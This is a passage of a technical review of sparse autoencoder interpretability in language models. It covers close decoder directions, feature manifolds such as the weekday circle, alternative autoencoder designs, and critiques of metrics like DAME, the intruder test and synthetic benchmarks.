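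Counting how many groups each latent is aligned with has the opposite bias. 94% of BatchTopK latents and 88% of Matryoshka latents were aligned with at most one group, but so were 89% of latents with a frozen random decoder. Most were aligned with none. A latent that rarely fires can hardly align with several groups, so sparsity alone produces a score that looks like monosemanticity.

Two other scores, from earlier work by Betti and colleagues, did favour trained dictionaries. The first measures whether the places that activate a latent look alike, and the second whether they lie near each other. Every trained dictionary averaged higher than any of the three frozen ones. But on AlphaEarth, the frozen decoders achieved 83% to 87% of the trained dictionaries' advantage over a uniform latent on the first score, and 69% to 81% on the second.

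Maps of individual latents showed differences in coverage that the counts did not. Benson and colleagues looked for latents that respond to vegetation in particular climates and mapped where each was most active. The best latents from the frozen decoder had 98% to 99% of their top locations in the right climate zones, slightly more than the best Matryoshka latents, but they covered much less of each zone. The frozen decoder's latent for dry savanna was confined to the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia, and its tropical latent missed the Congo basin. The Matryoshka latents also varied within a single image patch, while the frozen decoder's were active on almost every pixel.

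## Features whose directions should lie close together

The rotated dictionaries showed that bad latents can be well spread. Good latents can also lie close together, because if some of the network's own features do, an accurate dictionary needs close directions too. Penalizing the cosines between those directions would make the dictionary worse.

The standard example is the days of the week. If a network represents them as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and a dictionary has one latent pointing at each, neighbouring directions are 51.4° apart, with a cosine of 0.62. That is higher than the average for even the most clustered dictionary in the OrtSAE experiments. With more points on the circle, neighbours are closer still, with a cosine of 0.87 for the twelve months and 0.98 for 31 days of the month.

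A dictionary can also describe the circle with two perpendicular axes. It needs four directions, one for each end of each axis, because latents can't have negative activations. This dictionary reconstructs every day exactly and has much wider spread, but up to two latents fire at once, and at most one of the four directions can point directly at a day. Which description is better depends on how the network uses the circle.

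### The weekday circle in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder latents according to the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They did this for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle. The researchers call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups on how nearly each met this definition, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

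They also tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they overwrote the day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A model can also have the circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 has them but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right.

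Later work supports the circular arrangement but suggests that positions between the days don't represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that times of day moved a day's activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as times of day did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved from one of the days towards the centre, not along the arc between them.

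Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They acknowledge that weekdays are an easy case for this conclusion, since there are only seven of them, and that colours might behave differently.

The circle also plays a smaller part in the arithmetic than it first appeared to. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by computing 8 + 6 = 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and then converting 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier interventions if the circle encodes the starting month and a general mechanism does the addition.

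Seven separate weekday states would justify seven close latents better than a continuous ring would, because each latent could represent one state. The measured angles correspond to cosines of 0.50 to 0.72, but only within the plane of the circle. Weekdays may also differ in other dimensions, which would lower the cosines between their full directions.

Close directions in real dictionaries often belong to related concepts. The forum post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week and "yesterday". Another group has 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. This group contains both distinct but related concepts, such as north and south, and what looks like feature splitting, such as the four latents for north. The clustering method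 left more than 90% of Gemma-2-2B's latents ungrouped at every layer, so these groups don't show how common such closeness is.

### Closeness that training creates

Even when the network treats a circle as one feature, an autoencoder may break it into many close latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower limit on how many it needs. Take a feature of length $t$ that varies continuously in $d$ dimensions, and suppose only $k$ latents may fire for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents must satisfy

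$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. For a circle with one active latent, it is easy to compute the exact number. If $N$ directions are evenly spaced, the worst point lies $180°/N$ from the nearest one, which leaves an error of $\sin(180°/N)$. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, whose neighbours have a cosine of 0.98, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. With two latents active, four perpendicular directions leave no error at all.

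The limit rises steeply with dimension. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the limit by 100,000 if one latent is active and by ten if three are. The argument applies only to features that fill a continuous patch of their space, so it doesn't cover the seven days of the week, which are separate points that seven latents can represent exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that if the loss penalises the sum of activations, adding any new direction within the feature's space can lower the loss, even when the dictionary already has a full set of perpendicular axes. The new direction can represent some inputs with a smaller sum of activations, which is also why an autoencoder merges "red" and "square". The proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no such penalty.

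A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each firing on a narrower arc. Common feature manifolds could therefore use up latents that rarer features need. In one simulation with a single manifold whose loss fell slowly as latents were added, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

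The problem went away when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which suggests that the autoencoder had learned perpendicular axes. Real circles probably vary in this way too, since Engels and colleagues found that activations differed in intensity as well as angle.

The encoder probably explains this. A ReLU latent fires when the input's component along its encoder row exceeds a threshold, so the range of angles over which it fires depends on the input's distance from the origin. If the threshold is 0.9, the latent fires within 26° of its direction for points at distance 1, within 63° for points at distance 2, and never for points at distance 0.5. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that TopK latents, of which only the k most active fire on each input,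 can divide the space by angle instead. Michaud and colleagues ran these tests on ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK.

Their check of real dictionaries gave mixed results. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most directions were closer to their neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined further, every such neighbour was dead, so these latents were not covering a manifold together. In a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful share of latents had a very close neighbour, but these may just be duplicates, which that autoencoder's sparsity penalty does little to discourage.

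In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that five autoencoder designs all needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold in Llama-3.1-8B than the manifold has dimensions, and that the latents overlapped in what they covered. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the final digit, firing once every ten years. Latents for the same manifold therefore need not have similar decoder directions. The researchers also took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and could not sort them into the right groups by decoder cosine, but could by measuring which latents fired together. This test covered only nine latents, but it suggests that clustering by cosine, as Engels and colleagues did, will miss some manifolds.

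Some feature directions are already close together in the network before anyone trains a sparse autoencoder on it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how a network compresses features that tend to occur together. In the pentagon example, the features are unrelated, so any overlap causes errors. But if two words often appear together, then when a readout for one picks up some of the other's activity, the first word is usually present too. When the researchers heavily compressed word data to 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, and the statistics of the data also produced circular arrangements. A dictionary that spread these directions evenly would misrepresent how the network arranges them.

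### Putting a feature's directions in one group

Dalili and Mahdavi changed the unit that the autoencoder switches on and off from a single direction to a group of directions, rather than penalising close directions. Their autoencoder keeps the groups that respond most strongly to each input. Activating more directions within a chosen group does not count against sparsity, so training no longer favours covering a circle with many separate latents. An added penalty pushes each group towards using only the dimensions it needs.

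The GPT-2 experiment used 4,096 groups of six directions and kept 20 groups per token. It compared this design with three ordinary ones that had the same number of directions and an L0 of 120. The family tests use ten sets of related words, such as weekdays, countries and animals. Family absorption measures how far other latents or groups take over from the main ones for a family. Member prediction tests whether up to six directions, chosen for detecting the family, also reveal which member is present.

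| Measure | Grouped design | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, all main latents failing | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Family absorption, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |

Member prediction is the fairest evidence for the grouped design because every dictionary had the same limit of six directions. The family absorption test scores a whole group against single latents, which may favour groups. Shrinking the groups from six directions to two raised family absorption to 43.4%, so most of the grouped design's advantage on this test depends on having large groups. On the first-letter test, which scores individual directions in every design, BatchTopK did better than Matryoshka. Earlier results on Gemma and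 Llama showed the reverse, so the ranking of the ordinary designs may depend on the model or the training set-up.

The grouped design has lower interpretability scores and loses several times as much predictive performance as the ordinary designs. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which makes it harder to describe in a sentence than a latent for Mondays. In Mistral 7B, however, a single group preserved the complete circle of months in calendar order. Removing the component in that group's space cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in places where one was expected.

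Direction spread is a poor way to judge a dictionary whose directions come in groups. The autoencoder can rotate the axes inside a group without changing its output, and this can change the cosines between the group's directions. The useful comparison is between the spaces that different groups span.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching-pursuit autoencoders still give each latent a single direction, but their encoder chooses latents one at a time. An ordinary encoder computes every latent's activation at once. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) chooses the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains for a set number of steps.

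Suppose the decoder directions of two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the input lies exactly along the first. An encoder that only projected the input onto each direction would give activations of 1 and 0.8, so the second latent would fire for the first latent's feature. Matching pursuit chooses the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing to activate the second. But if both features are present with strength 1, matching pursuit gives the first latent an activation of 1.8 and the second only 0.36. An encoder can therefore separate close directions as long as their features rarely occur together, as with days of the week.

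Costa and colleagues measured overlap in trained dictionaries as the largest sum of absolute cosines between one latent's decoder direction and those of any $r$ others. On vision models, matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more overall than ordinary ones, but the latents active on the same input overlapped less. The lower overlap among latents active together follows partly from the method, since each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just chosen, regardless of what that direction represents. A measure of spread across the whole dictionary would reflect only the greater overall overlap, which would count against the matching-pursuit design.

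They also computed the effective rank of the co-activation matrix, which measures how strongly latents fire together. The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns of joint firing, so ten equally strong patterns would give a rank of ten. For matching pursuit, it kept rising as they allowed more active latents, while for ordinary designs it soon levelled off. Matching pursuit therefore uses more varied combinations of latents, but those combinations aren't necessarily meaningful.

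A synthetic test with known features gives more direct evidence. It had 11 general concepts and nine specific ones, with three specific concepts under each of three general ones. When the specific concepts under the same general concept overlapped only slightly, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. Matryoshka kept the two levels separate but pushed the directions of related specific concepts too far apart. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the angles within them. When the overlap was high, it also made errors, and eventually distorted the angles within a level to keep the levels separate.

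Matching pursuit can also exploit overlap unrelated to hierarchy. In *SynthSAEBench*, packing the same features into fewer dimensions made ordinary autoencoders reconstruct less accurately. Matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. Its good reconstruction of real models' activations is therefore weak evidence that its close directions are correct.

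### "Animal" plus what is specific to dogs

In the synthetic hierarchy, every general concept was perpendicular to the specific concepts under it. Costa and colleagues based this on work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models tend to represent general and specific concepts in perpendicular spaces, while concepts on the same level may overlap. This suggests an objection to the case for close directions, since they may just repeat a shared part that a better dictionary would store once.

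Let $p$ be the direction for "animal", and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the directions for what is specific to dogs and to cats, all perpendicular and of equal length. One dictionary has latents for "animal", "dog" and "cat", with directions $p$, $p+s_1$ and $p+s_2$ before scaling. The cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 0.71, and between "dog" and "cat" it is 0.5. A second dictionary has latents with directions $p$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the cosine between any two is zero. Both reconstruct dogs and cats exactly, but the first uses one active latent for a dog and the second uses two. In this example, how close the directions lie depends on which dictionary is used to describe the same data, and absorption produces the first one.

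Ordinary training can't show which description the network uses, because it rejects the second even when it is correct. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet if its loss penalises the sum of activations. For two latents $a$ and $b$ with an angle $\theta$ between their directions, where $b$ is sometimes inactive, it requires

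$$-\cos\theta \in \text{the range of } \frac{z_b - \bar z_b}{\bar z_b} \text{ on inputs where } a \text{ is off}$$

where $z_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $\bar z_b$ is its average. Let $a$ be "dog" and $b$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression always equals −1. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. At any other angle, including a right angle, training can lower the loss by changing the latents. Splitting "dog" into breeds removes the conflict, and so does absorption, because the latents then no longer fire together.

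Dorrell tested the condition on 3,700 latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder that fired often enough to measure. On text like the training data, none of their roughly 14 million pairs broke the condition, which means that none of these latents fired only when another of them did. Some pairs did break it on French, German and computer code. The result on training-like text reflects the training objective, so it isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks hierarchies. The condition doesn't cover TopK, though TopK also rewards complete absorption.

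The reply explains why "animal" and "dog" lie close together better than it explains the weekday circle. If the parts specific to each day were perpendicular and equally long, subtracting what all seven days share would leave every pair with a cosine of −1/6. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours would still have a cosine of 0.62 after the subtraction, and the most distant days −0.90. Gupta and colleagues put all seven days into the same natural sentences and subtracted each sentence's average, and the circle remained. They looked at the plane that shows the circle best, so the next step is to compute the cosines in the full activation space. This needs no sparse autoencoder, so the training objective can't affect the result.

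For hierarchies, testing whether the network uses shared and specific parts separately would require interventions. A researcher could estimate the shared "animal" direction from dogs and cats, then remove it from activations for horses. If the network uses the parts separately, it should lose what is true of animals in general but keep what is specific to horses. Swapping the specific parts should change only what is specific to each animal. If the shared direction works only for the animals used to estimate it, "dog" and "horse" are better treated as whole features with close directions. The researcher would also have to rule out edits that work through pathways the network doesn't normally use.

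## Redundancy and monosemanticity across hundreds of autoencoders

Some of a network's features may lie close together, so close decoder directions aren't necessarily a fault. Another way to judge closeness is to check whether dictionaries with closer directions also have less interpretable latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured both properties across more than 600 dictionaries.

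### Five questions about a dictionary

Researchers often explain a model's output by listing the latents responsible for it. Zhang and Wang argue that such a list makes sense only if latents match concepts one to one and the list is short enough to read. They derive five criteria from this goal.

| Criterion | Question | Stand-in measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Does each concept have only one latent? | Pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
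| Completeness | Does every concept have a latent? | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | Does each latent stand for only one concept? | DAME, explained below |
| No dead units | Does every latent stand for something? | How often each latent fires |
| Few active units | Can a person read the list for one input? | L0 |

Duplicated latents can still be monosemantic, and a latent that merges two concepts doesn't have to duplicate another latent. A dictionary with exactly one latent per concept could still have thousands of latents active on one input.

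Dictionary size links the first four criteria. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or merge concepts, and one with more has to duplicate concepts or leave latents dead. This assumes a fixed list of concepts. Separate latents for dog breeds are redundant if the list stops at "dog" but necessary if it includes breeds. Zhang and Wang have no such list for a real language model, so they use stand-in measures.

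### How DAME scores a latent

DAME stands for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. A latent's dominance is its average share of the total activation on an input:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{a_i(x)}{\sum_j a_j(x)}\right]$$

The ten latents that fired most often carried 7.8% of the activation in the median dictionary, and over 30% in some. DAME works as follows:

1. Compute every latent's dominance, typically on 1,600 passages of 16 tokens. Drop latents that fire in fewer than 80 passages, divide the rest into quarters by dominance, and draw 20 from each quarter.
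2. Sort the passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, reads the top 20 and describes what activates the latent. It sees which token had the strongest effect but not the activation values, and its instructions allow at most 15 words.
3. Sort passages outside the top 20 into three bins of 20: the strongest, the next strongest, and the weakest, which may include passages where the latent doesn't fire.
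4. Ask Mistral-7B 20 questions. Each one shows a passage from every bin and asks the model to rank the three by activation, using only the description.

The score is the share of questions with all three passages in the right order, so random guessing gets one in six, or 17%.

Using three levels avoids a weakness of yes-or-no tests. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample may contain no positive examples, and a judge that always predicts the latent won't fire would make any description look accurate. The standard SAEBench test, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, reduces this problem by adding four activating passages to ten random ones, but a judge that always answered "no" would still get 10 of 14 right for a rare latent.

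In a controlled test of 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang wrote two descriptions for each. Both gave the same conditions for the latent to fire, but they differed on which of two contexts activated it more. DAME identified the correct description all 80 times, compared with 67 for a method that predicts activation values and at most 22 for yes-or-no methods. DAME is therefore sensitive to activation strength, but strength may have little to do with monosemanticity. If a latent cleanly represents a yes-or-no concept, differences between strong activations may be noise. A judge with a perfect description would then place the weakest of the three passages correctly and guess the order of the other two, scoring 50%.

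The order of the passages could also inflate scores. In the published procedure, the correct answer to every question is A, then B, then C. If the judge saw the passages in that order, it could score well just by answering in sequence, which would help latents with useless descriptions most. Zhang and Wang mention varying the order only for the controlled test.

### When ten latents carry 30% of the activation

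DAME reports a score for each quarter, and also an average weighted by dominance:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents. Of these, 990 are clear and score 0.90, while ten are unclear and score 0.20 but carry 30% of the activation. The plain average is

$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.893$$

and the weighted average is

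$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.69$$

Almost all latents are clear, but the few that are hard to describe contribute nearly a third of the activation that someone explaining an output has to interpret.

DAME's sampling makes this weighted average hard to estimate. It draws only 20 of the 250 latents in the dominant quarter, so 43% of the time it misses all ten unclear ones and the estimate is 0.90. If the other latents are equally dominant, the estimate falls to 0.66 when the sample includes one unclear latent and 0.54 when it includes two. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the chance of drawing at least one of the ten most dominant is about 1%. Scoring all the top latents and sampling the rest would be more reliable.

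The average for the dominant quarter would be 0.872, just 2.8 points below the other quarters, so it would barely reveal the problem either. A small gap between quarters can therefore come from a slight weakness in many latents or a severe one in a few.

The choice of weight also matters. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* scales decoder directions to length one, then weights latents by their average squared activation. A latent that fires at strength 10 on 1% of inputs has the same average activation as one that fires at strength 1 on 10%, but ten times the average squared activation. Zhang and Wang's formula leaves out the length of the decoder direction, so it can misstate a latent's contribution when lengths vary.

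### Are dominant latents worse?

Zhang and Wang combined 456 published dictionaries with 162 they trained themselves, each on about 74 million tokens. The dictionaries had 4,096 to 131,072 latents and covered five small language models, the largest being Gemma-2-2B. They report sampling over 28,000 latents. At 80 per dictionary, that is about 350 of the 618 dictionaries, so DAME may have covered only part of the collection.

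Dominant latents averaged 61.8% on DAME, against 64.1% for the other three quarters of latents, and scored lower in 65% of dictionaries. The table breaks these results down by autoencoder design. A gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-anneal is a ReLU design whose sparsity penalty changes during training. The last column gives the share of the 100 most dominant latents with a cosine of at least 0.7 to some other latent.

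| Design | Median L0 | DAME, dominant quarter | DAME, other quarters | Top 100 with a close partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 18.5% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 61.6% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| TopK | 100 | 59.2% | 64.3% | 20.9% |
| P-anneal | 292 | 67.1% | 70.2% | 16.9% |
| ReLU | 354 | 60.5% | 61.6% | 71.4% |
| JumpReLU | 682 | 58.7% | 57.6% | 29.2% |
| Gated | 1,383 | 60.8% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

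The gap is largest in the three designs with the lowest L0 and reverses in the two with the highest. Zhang and Wang suggest that dominance means little when hundreds of latents share the activation. The pattern also weakens in larger models. Dominant latents scored lower in 75% of dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, where chance would give about 50%.

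Some of the gap could come from how DAME builds its questions. The first two bins hold neighbouring groups of 20 passages. These groups can differ a lot in strength for a latent that fires on 80 passages, but they are nearly the same for one that fires on 1,000. That makes the questions harder for latents that fire often, as dominant ones tend to. Zhang and Wang therefore compared dominant latents with others that fired about equally often, and the gap was still 2.1 points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.1). This is good evidence that firing frequency doesn't explain the gap, although the two sets of latents may still differ in what they represent.

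The gap also depends on the scoring rule. In two dictionaries where DAME found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same latents showed no gap. Descriptions of dominant latents predicted when those latents fired as well as descriptions of other latents did, but they were worse at predicting how strongly the latents fired. This falls short of showing that dominant latents mix unrelated concepts.

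The redundancy result is clearer. In the median dictionary, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many close partners as the average active latent, and the pattern held for cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Still, only 0.2% to 3.8% of latents in the dominant quarter had a close partner, depending on the design, though the share was much higher among the top ten.

These figures depend on removing dead latents. In JumpReLU dictionaries, about half of the close pairs within a quarter involved a dead latent. Zhang and Wang attribute such pairs to directions that stayed near their random starting values, but this can't be the whole explanation. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 between random directions is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so something must have moved the dead latents closer together.

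### Correlations between redundancy and monosemanticity

Zhang and Wang do not report whether a dictionary's redundancy correlates with its monosemanticity, either across designs or within one. Their closest results combine the two. They ranked 246 SAEBench dictionaries by low redundancy and by automated interpretability score, multiplied each dictionary's two ranks, and compared the product with scores on other benchmarks.

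| Quantities compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Combined rank and absorption result | 0.25 |
| Combined rank and targeted probe perturbation, 65,536 latents | 0.23 |
| Combined rank and RAVEL, 4,096 latents | −0.45 |
| Combined rank and RAVEL, 65,536 latents | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Reconstruction and interpretability score | −0.66 |

We can't tell from a product of two ranks which of them matters. The last row is a reason to be cautious about the RAVEL results, because RAVEL scores had a correlation of 0.97 with reconstruction. Dictionaries with good interpretability scores tended to reconstruct poorly, which could explain the negative RAVEL results even if low redundancy helps.

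In a rough calculation from the averages for the seven designs, those with more close partners among their top 100 latents had lower DAME scores, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Counting only partners within the dominant quarter weakens the correlation to −0.57. With seven designs, the first correlation only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second falls well short.

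L0 could account for much of this relationship. Across the same designs, median L0 has a rank correlation of −0.75 with the DAME score and 0.68 with redundancy. The base model matters too. Dictionaries for the TinyStories model averaged 67% on DAME, and those for OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, averaged 44%. Yet among ReLU dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 29% of dominant latents were redundant for TinyStories and 4% for OPT-125M. Comparing base models would therefore suggest that more redundancy goes with higher DAME scores, the opposite of the pattern across designs.

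Measuring correlations within a single design would remove some of these differences, but the available scores may be too noisy to detect such correlations. Chanin found moderate agreement between quality measures in how they ranked dictionaries of different designs (0.44), but very little in how they ranked variants of Matryoshka (0.08). Only seven of the 34 measures reliably distinguished those variants, and automated interpretability was not one of them.

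Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that redundancy makes latents unclear, because a low L0, a short training run or a particular kind of text could cause both. The OrtSAE experiment is better evidence about cause because it changed only the penalty on close directions, and average interpretability scores hardly changed. Running DAME on those dictionaries would show whether dominant latents improved even though the average hardly did.

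### Is a close pair redundant in meaning?

Zhang and Wang measure redundancy on the decoder because the encoder must also keep each latent inactive on most inputs. If two latents had the same encoder row, they would always fire together, and training could merge them to reduce the number of active latents. The ordinary loss does not similarly encourage merging latents that write the same direction on different inputs.

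To check whether latents with close decoder directions have similar meanings, they compared the two latents' descriptions in each of 95,206 pairs. Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with decoder cosine, and the correlation was positive in 130 of 136 dictionaries. They also examined when the latents in each pair fired.

| Firing pattern | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
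|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same inputs | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Largely separate inputs | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity are much more likely to be duplicates, but fewer than a third of these close pairs fire on nearly the same inputs. A pair can also pass the threshold because one latent merges concepts, since a latent for "red square" can be this close to the latent for "red".

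Some close pairs of latents have related but distinct meanings. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "they" and another on "he" or "she". Their cosine similarity is 0.76, but they never fired together in a fresh sample of text. Merging them would lose the distinction between singular and plural.

Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for latents that write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Their main example is a pair with a cosine of 0.74, one firing on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts across 18 prompts. This is evidence that the two directions share an effect, but only on one word, which the researchers picked after exploratory tests.

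Whether these latents have the same effect in ordinary text is a separate question. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* shows that, if the rest of the network responds linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_1, Jd_2)$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ measures how strongly they fire together and $J$ converts a change in activations into a change in output. The article latent fired 316 times, the possessive latent 57 times, and both together only seven times. If all activations were equally strong, $\rho_{\text{act}}$ would be 0.05, so their effects across ordinary text could hardly be similar. The two directions do much the same thing when a researcher inserts them, but the latents do it in different places.

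Other comparisons also find that decoder cosine similarity is an incomplete guide to meaning. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports that a latent's nearest neighbours by decoder direction need not share its topic. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that two latents can jointly activate a later one even if each has low cosine similarity with it.

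### Scoring latents without descriptions

In most of Zhang and Wang's experiments, Mistral-7B both wrote the descriptions and judged them. To test how much this mattered, they tried every combination of Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the two roles, using six dictionaries. Dominant latents scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, although these six dictionaries already had unusually large gaps.

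A low score can mean that the latent is unclear, that its description is poor, or that the judge misapplied the description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the description. In their intruder test, an evaluator reads four passages that activate a latent with similar strength and one that does not activate it, then tries to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

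Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%. Their scores correlated at 0.84 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 0.50 for a standard test based on descriptions. Part of that difference comes from giving people and the model the same task. The choice of judge still mattered, as Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of Mistral-7B, averaged only 27%.

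They also tried replacing the language-model judge with a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to check whether activating passages resembled one another more than they resembled other passages. This took much less compute, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, probably because it compared whole passages and gave little weight to the token that activated the latent.

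The intruder test is not a strict test of monosemanticity either. Suppose a latent fires equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles. Half the time, three of the four activating passages will share one topic, and the fourth will look as odd as the intruder. An evaluator who guesses between those two and gets every other case right would score 75%, above the human average, even though the latent represents two unrelated concepts.

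## Tests in which the true features are known

DAME and the intruder test both depend on a reader guessing what a latent represents. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by studying a network trained on something with a known state, such as a board game, or by generating the activations themselves. Because they know the features in advance, they can compare them with a dictionary's decoder directions and check whether each latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present.

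### Matching directions, then firing

The usual score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is really an average of cosines. An algorithm pairs latents with true features one to one so that the total absolute cosine is as large as possible. With $h$ latents and $N$ features, the score is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(h, N)}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\cos(d_i, f_j)|$$

Suppose there are three perpendicular features and three latents. The first latent points along $f_1$, the second along $0.8f_1 + 0.6f_2$, and the third along $f_3$. The best one-to-one pairing matches the second latent with $f_2$, even though that latent is closer to $f_1$, because the first latent matches $f_1$ exactly. The cosines are 1, 0.6 and 1, so the MCC is 0.87. If each latent were matched with its closest feature instead, the average would be 0.93, which would hide that no latent points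 along $f_2$.

To score firing, *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision, $P$, is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall, $R$, is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 100 inputs contain $f_1$ and the second latent fires on 60 inputs, 45 of which contain $f_1$, the latent has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.56.

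A dictionary needs to do well on both scores. MCC does not measure the encoder, so a latent can have exactly the right direction and still fire at the wrong times. Random directions also get an MCC above zero, almost 0.15 for 4,096 directions and 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

### Known facts about a board

Karvonen and colleagues measured concept coverage on chess and Othello networks that learned only from lists of moves. The chess network learned from 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Simple classifiers can read the positions of the pieces from its activations. The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game. For Othello, they measured coverage against a list of 128 facts.

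Coverage uses only the best latent for each fact, so it penalises feature splitting. Suppose five latents each detect a different fifth of the positions with a knight on F3, and none ever fires by mistake. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the coverage score for that fact is only 0.33.

The researchers' other measure, board reconstruction, combines the latents for each fact. They used 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates a fact with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its latents fired, then compared the predicted boards with the real ones. Under this rule, the five knight latents would together detect every case, so a dictionary can reconstruct the whole board and still have low coverage.

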